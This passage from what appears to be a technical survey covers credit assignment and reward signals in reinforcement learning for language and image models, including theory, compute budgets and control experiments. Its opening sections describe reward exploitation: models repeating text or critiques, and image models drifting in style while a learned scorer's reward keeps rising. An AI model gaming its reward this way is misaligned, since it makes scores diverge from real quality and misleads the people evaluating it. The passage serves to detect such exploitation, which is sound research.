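The text "Let us check. Let us check. Let us check." has 11 pairs of adjacent items, counting words and periods. Only four of the pairs are different, so the repeat score is 1 − 4/11, or 0.64. With an ordinary PRM, the repeat score approached 1 while accuracy fell. The measure removes formulas first, so it misses an answer that repeats only equations. It also misses repetition in different words, and finding that requires reading some of the highest-scoring answers.

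The same failure can occur when a model learns to write critiques. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a grader earned process reward when its critiques matched those written by people. After long training, it repeated the same critiques, its responses became extremely long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The remedy was to have the model comparing the critiques check for repeated arguments first.

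A model's outputs can lose diversity while each one still looks good. Engineers can check an image model by generating many pictures from the same prompt with different starting noise and measuring how similar they are. Comparing pictures across prompts also helps, since DDPO's grassy background for a shark would look harmless in a set of horses. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a model that began to add people to its pictures for no good reason and drifted towards an animated style. For text models, engineers can check whether repeated attempts at a problem still use different approaches. Some loss of diversity is normal as a model learns what works, so it is stronger evidence of exploitation when an independent measure of quality also falls.

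The most direct evidence of exploitation is a measured reward that keeps rising while an independent measure falls. For mathematics, the independent measure can be accuracy on problems with known answers that were kept out of training. For pictures, it can be a different scorer or, better, human judges. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines exploitation as scores going up while people think the pictures have become worse. It also finds that the highest reasonable score differs between prompts, so an average can hide exploitation on prompts that have already reached their limit.

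A second learned scorer is a weaker check if it resembles the first. Two preference models trained on similar human ratings may both give high scores to oversaturated colours. Engineers can also test the training scorer directly by altering examples. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses solutions altered in ways verified to change their correctness, and measures whether the altered version gets a higher PRM score. If a wrong version scores higher than the right one, a policy could learn to make the same change.

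All these checks need to continue throughout training because exploitation can begin late. In *Pref-GRPO*'s experiments with HPSv2, picture quality collapsed at around step 160 while the score kept rising. The unwanted people and animated style in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* appeared in pictures from step 780. In that paper, a KL penalty and tighter clipping delayed these problems, so a short run with such limits can look safe even if a longer one would fail.

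## Testing whether a denser signal is worth its cost

Scoring individual steps usually takes extra labels, reward calls or computation. Theory gives some idea of when step labels save data, but only experiments can show whether the saving is worth the extra resources, and few published experiments are designed to test this.

### How much data step labels save

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared labelling a fixed set of trajectories with the true reward of every step and labelling them with only the total reward. They proved that learning from totals multiplies the data needed by at most a polynomial in the number of steps, H.

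The proof assumes that the data cover what the new policy will do. The measure of coverage is

$$C = \max_{h,\,s,\,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_h(s,a)}$$

where d_h(s, a) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step h, under either the new policy π or the policy that produced the data. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and the data come from coin flips. If the state records only the step number, a policy that always takes the first action takes it twice as often as the data do, so C is 2. Its complete trajectory, however, has a chance of only about one in a million of appearing in any one sample. Coverage of single steps is therefore a much weaker requirement than coverage of whole trajectories.

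The learning method fits a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals, then treats the fitted rewards as labels. With n trajectories, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most about

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here J is the policy's true expected reward, Ĵ is its expected reward under the fitted step rewards, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance of failure.

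The fitted rewards might overrate an early step and underrate a later one by the same amount. The totals would still match, but a policy that took only the overrated step would look better than it is. The proof shows that such errors can't be large in states that are common in the data. Suppose two routes lead to the same state, and the fitted rewards are 0.2 too high on the first route and correct on the second. By the Markov property, what happens next doesn't depend on the route. A later error of −0.2 would therefore correct the total for the first route but make the total for the second 0.2 too low, and the mistake would show up in the fit. Large errors can go undetected only in states that are rare in the data, and the new policy visits those states at most C times as often as they appear there.

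In text generation, two different routes never lead to the same state, because the state contains everything written so far. Jia and colleagues note that covering single steps therefore means covering whole trajectories, so C in the coin-flip example rises from 2 to about a million. Learning from step labels also depends on C, so the comparison between the two kinds of label still holds, but both guarantees may require more data than anyone could collect.

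The theorem also concerns only the number of trajectories, not computation, and it applies to a learner that fits rewards to existing data, not one that follows noisy policy gradients. Its "step labels" are shares of the final reward. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, the true step rewards are zero until the end, so step labels contain the same information as outcome labels. The theorem does not cover labels that add new information, such as a mathematician's note that the third line of a solution is wrong.

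They also show that maximising the sum of another policy's exact advantages, which rollouts are used to estimate, also maximises the original reward, whichever policy supplies the advantages. Maximising the sum of its chances of success instead can lead to a worse policy. This supports Setlur and colleagues' argument for rewarding progress, provided that each step also gets credit for later advantages.

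### Later results

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the polynomial factor. In an H-step task where each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories when only total rewards are observed. The known lower bound with step rewards is H³/ε². Learning from totals therefore takes about H times as much data, or 20 times as much for a 20-step task, ignoring constants. The extra factor appears even in a simple chain with one state per step and two actions, so it comes from adding up the rewards and not from exploration.

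The gap becomes exponential if success requires every step to be right. For example, if a combination lock has 20 switches, each up or down, only about one random setting in a million opens it, and the others reveal almost nothing. If each switch had a light that showed whether it was right, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination. Ren and Xie prove that when only the final outcome is observed in such a case, any method that learns from fixed data may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even if C is at most 2. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which assumes that the final reward is a sum of step rewards.

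A mathematical proof resembles the lock, because one wrong step can invalidate it. But a pretrained model chooses its steps better than chance. If it gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 36% of its attempts, so end rewards are quite informative. The exponential result matters most for problems that the model almost never solves.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that choose their own trajectories, as models do in reinforcement learning. Under a similar coverage condition, learning from end rewards again takes at most about H times as many attempts as learning from step rewards. The exception is a class of two-step tasks in which each reward is a simple function of d features. These tasks can be learned in about d²/ε² attempts with step rewards, but the number needed with end rewards grows exponentially with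 d. Credit assignment can therefore be hard even when a task has few steps.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by assuming that each later step blurs the effect of earlier ones. If a fraction η of the signal survives each step, n samples can identify the effect of a step only within roughly

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

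steps of the outcome, where Δ² is the initial strength of the signal. With 10,000 samples and Δ² = 0.2, this limit is 47 steps for η = 0.85 and 72 for η = 0.90. At η = 0.85, reaching ten steps further takes five times as many samples. Sampling more outputs from the same starting point helps little if their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones. Emadi places this setting outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because C grows exponentially with the number of steps.

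This applies to reasoning only to the extent that the signal fades. In the 50-choice example it doesn't fade, because the tenth choice settles the outcome 40 steps later. A dropped minus sign may also persist to the end of a solution. Emadi also uses fading to explain why critics give nearly constant predictions for early steps. But the critic in the VinePPO tests made larger errors towards the end of a solution, so fading can't be the whole explanation.

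### A fair experiment

A fair test starts both methods from the same model and trains them on the same prompts. It also tunes both with equal effort, because a new method easily beats a badly tuned baseline. Flow-GRPO, for example, scored far lower on GenEval as a baseline for Stepwise-Flow-GRPO than its own developers reported. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no simple rule, such as "smaller is better", for setting the weight of GRPO's KL penalty, so copying a default value may put GRPO at a disadvantage.

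The experiment needs two budgets. The first fixes the number of reward calls, which are requests to score an output, including rollouts and unfinished outputs. This matters most when scoring takes a lot of time or money, as with human judgments or a long software test. The second fixes total computation, including generation, rollouts, reward models, critics, and any earlier data labelling and training for a process reward model. For agents, it should also include the computation used to run and reset the environment.

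Comparing two methods requires several training runs of each, with different random seeds, to tell a real difference from luck. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the difference between the two methods has a standard error of 1.4 points with one run each and 0.6 points with five. Sampling many answers from one trained model can't replace additional runs, because it measures only the variation in that model's answers.

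The final evaluation should use problems that were not used in training or tuning and, where possible, a scorer that was not used there either. The experimenters should also decide in advance which checkpoint of each model to evaluate, because picking the best one afterwards can hide a collapse late in training, as it would have in PURE's PRM-only runs.

Zhang audited 42 papers that propose credit assignment methods for language models. Forty compared the new method with a baseline that scores whole trajectories, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget between the two. Ten repeated the training, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty. The papers aren't a random sample, but enough of them lack these checks to cast doubt on small reported gains.

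### A budget example

Suppose an end-reward method samples 512 answers per update. Generating them takes 4 GPU-minutes and training on them takes 2. A denser method adds three rollouts at each of four evenly spaced points in every answer. Each rollout is half as long as an answer on average, so the 12 rollouts per answer take as much generation as six answers and add 24 GPU-minutes per update. A sparser version makes three rollouts from the midpoint only, which adds 6 GPU-minutes. The table shows what each method might need to reach 60% accuracy.

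| Method | Updates | GPU-minutes per update | Total GPU-hours | Reward calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End reward only | 600 | 6 | 60 | 307,200 |
| Rollouts at four points | 200 | 30 | 100 | 1,331,200 |
| Rollouts at one point | 250 | 12 | 50 | 512,000 |

A graph of accuracy against training steps would show the method with four points learning three times as fast as the end-reward method, but the four-point method uses two thirds more GPU time in total. It would have to finish within 120 updates to match the end-reward method's GPU time. The method with one point uses less GPU time than the end-reward method but makes more reward calls, so it is the better choice if a program checks the answers almost for free, and probably the worse one if people check them.

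Experimenters should also tune how the end-reward method uses a larger compute budget. With 30 GPU-minutes per update, it could train on 2,560 answers instead of 512, which might work better than making five times as many small updates.

The compute used to set up a denser signal can also change the result. Suppose labeling data for a process reward model and training it takes 80 GPU-hours, and using the model cuts each run from 60 GPU-hours to 40. It takes four runs to recover the initial 80 GPU-hours, if the model stays accurate for all of them.

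In real methods too, needing fewer updates doesn't necessarily mean using proportionally less computation. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO needed fewer rounds than Flow-GRPO, but each round took longer. Liu and colleagues report in their GRPO survey that SuperFlow used 5.4% to 56.3% of the original training steps. But SuperFlow also changes how many images it samples for each prompt, so we can't determine how much computation it saved from the number of steps alone.

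### Controls that isolate credit

Even at equal cost, a dense method may win for reasons unrelated to credit. It may have a better critic, make larger updates or train on more outputs. Changing the step scores while leaving everything else alone can separate these explanations. If the three stretches of the algebra problem from the first section are equally long, two controls would change their advantages as follows:

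| Training signal | Helpful substitution | Dropped minus sign | Rest of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Shuffled | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Spread evenly | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Shuffling the step scores keeps their values but assigns them to the wrong steps. If training works equally well with shuffled scores, the method's benefit can't come from finding the right steps. Giving every step the average score keeps the information about the answer as a whole. A process reward model may help simply because it distinguishes a nearly correct answer from a hopeless one, and this control preserves that benefit. Averaging also makes the typical weight smaller, so this control needs its own learning rate.

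*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why both controls are useful. Its method gives each action a mixture of a whole-run advantage and a step advantage, in proportions set by a score for each step. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 96.9% of the time. Success fell by 8.4 points, to 88.5%, when the scores were shuffled within each run, but by only about 4 points when every step used the same mixture. Because badly placed weights were worse than equal ones, the shuffled control alone would have made the benefit of good placement look about twice as large as it was.

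Shuffling also destroys any pattern that depends only on position, so a third control gives every step the average score for its position. This would be particularly useful for image models. In TempFlow-GRPO, most of the gain on GenEval came from making larger updates for early denoising steps, which doesn't require scoring the steps of each picture.

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) introduces CompPO, which replaces the constant factor in generalized advantage estimation with one that depends on how narrowly the model's attention is focused at each token. CompPO also has a new critic that reuses the model's internal activations. Shuffling the factors or basing them only on position lowered performance, so the match between factors and tokens mattered.

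Shi and colleagues trained all four combinations of the two changes, with five seeds each, to separate their effects. The varying factor with a standard critic reached 55.2%, the new critic with a constant factor reached 56.4%, and both changes together reached 61.4%. The reported interaction between the changes implies about 52.6% with neither. The new critic alone therefore added about 4 points and the varying factor alone about 3, but together they added about 9. GRPO, tuned over the same grid of learning rates and KL weights, reached 53.8%.

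CompPO beat GRPO by 7.6 points on the development problems but by 4.3 points on a separate final evaluation. The second figure is the safer estimate because developers can unintentionally tune a method to its development problems. With a different base model, CompPO led by 3.9 points on the final evaluation.

### Comparisons under one setup

Scores from separate papers can't be combined into a reliable ranking. For example, ordinary PPO beat GRPO in the VinePPO paper's tests but did far worse than GRPO in the VC-PPO experiments. Secondary sources can also differ from the original papers. Liu and colleagues list GenEval scores of 0.74 for DenseGRPO and 0.71 for Flow-GRPO, while the DenseGRPO paper gives 0.97 and 0.95. Zhang removed a table of reported gains for this reason and now publishes only what each paper measured and disclosed.

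Rerunning the methods in one setup is better, but the people who do it have usually developed one of the methods being compared. *ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared its method with GRPO and two tree methods, SPO-tree and TreePO, on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, all four methods used the same training problems, length limits and number of updates. Each model was evaluated on six mathematics tests.

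ProbePO estimates value at only a few points in an answer, chosen where the model is most uncertain about its next tokens. It samples several completions from each point and pulls their average towards the average reward for the prompt, which accepts some bias to reduce noise. The advantage of token t is then

$$A_t = A_{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha\,(u_t - \bar u)$$

where u_t is the scaled change in estimated value over the stretch that contains the token, ū is the average of u_t over the answer, and α sets the strength of the correction. The correction averages to zero, so every answer keeps the average weight it would have under GRPO. GRPO therefore serves as the evenly spread control. ProbePO doesn't train on the extra completions, so unlike a tree method it can't gain from having more training examples.

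ProbePO beat GRPO in all 18 combinations of model and test and came first among the four methods in 16. Its average lead over GRPO was 1.7, 1.9 and 2.9 points on the three models, and it stayed ahead when both methods had the same training time. In a separate comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, ProbePO scored higher than VinePPO on all six tests and took 76% less time. These results are good evidence for measuring value at a few well-chosen points, but weaker evidence about how the other methods rank, because the people who ran the comparisons also developed ProbePO and had more reason to tune it than the others.

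Independent comparisons of several credit methods are scarce. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* covers three algorithms, but neither GRPO nor DAPO uses a critic, and all three also differ in clipping, KL penalties or sampling, so ranking them would provide little evidence about credit assignment. Wei and colleagues come closer to testing credit assignment, because they varied the batch size and found that PPO's lead over GRPO depended on it.

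Such a result shows only that a method is better within a range of budgets. Zhang considers it an open question whether a fixed amount of computation is better used to generate more trajectories with a shared score or fewer with more precise credit. Zhang conjectures that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as trajectories get longer. In Wei and colleagues' terminal experiments, though, the critic's advantage nearly disappeared with the largest batches, even on long trajectories.
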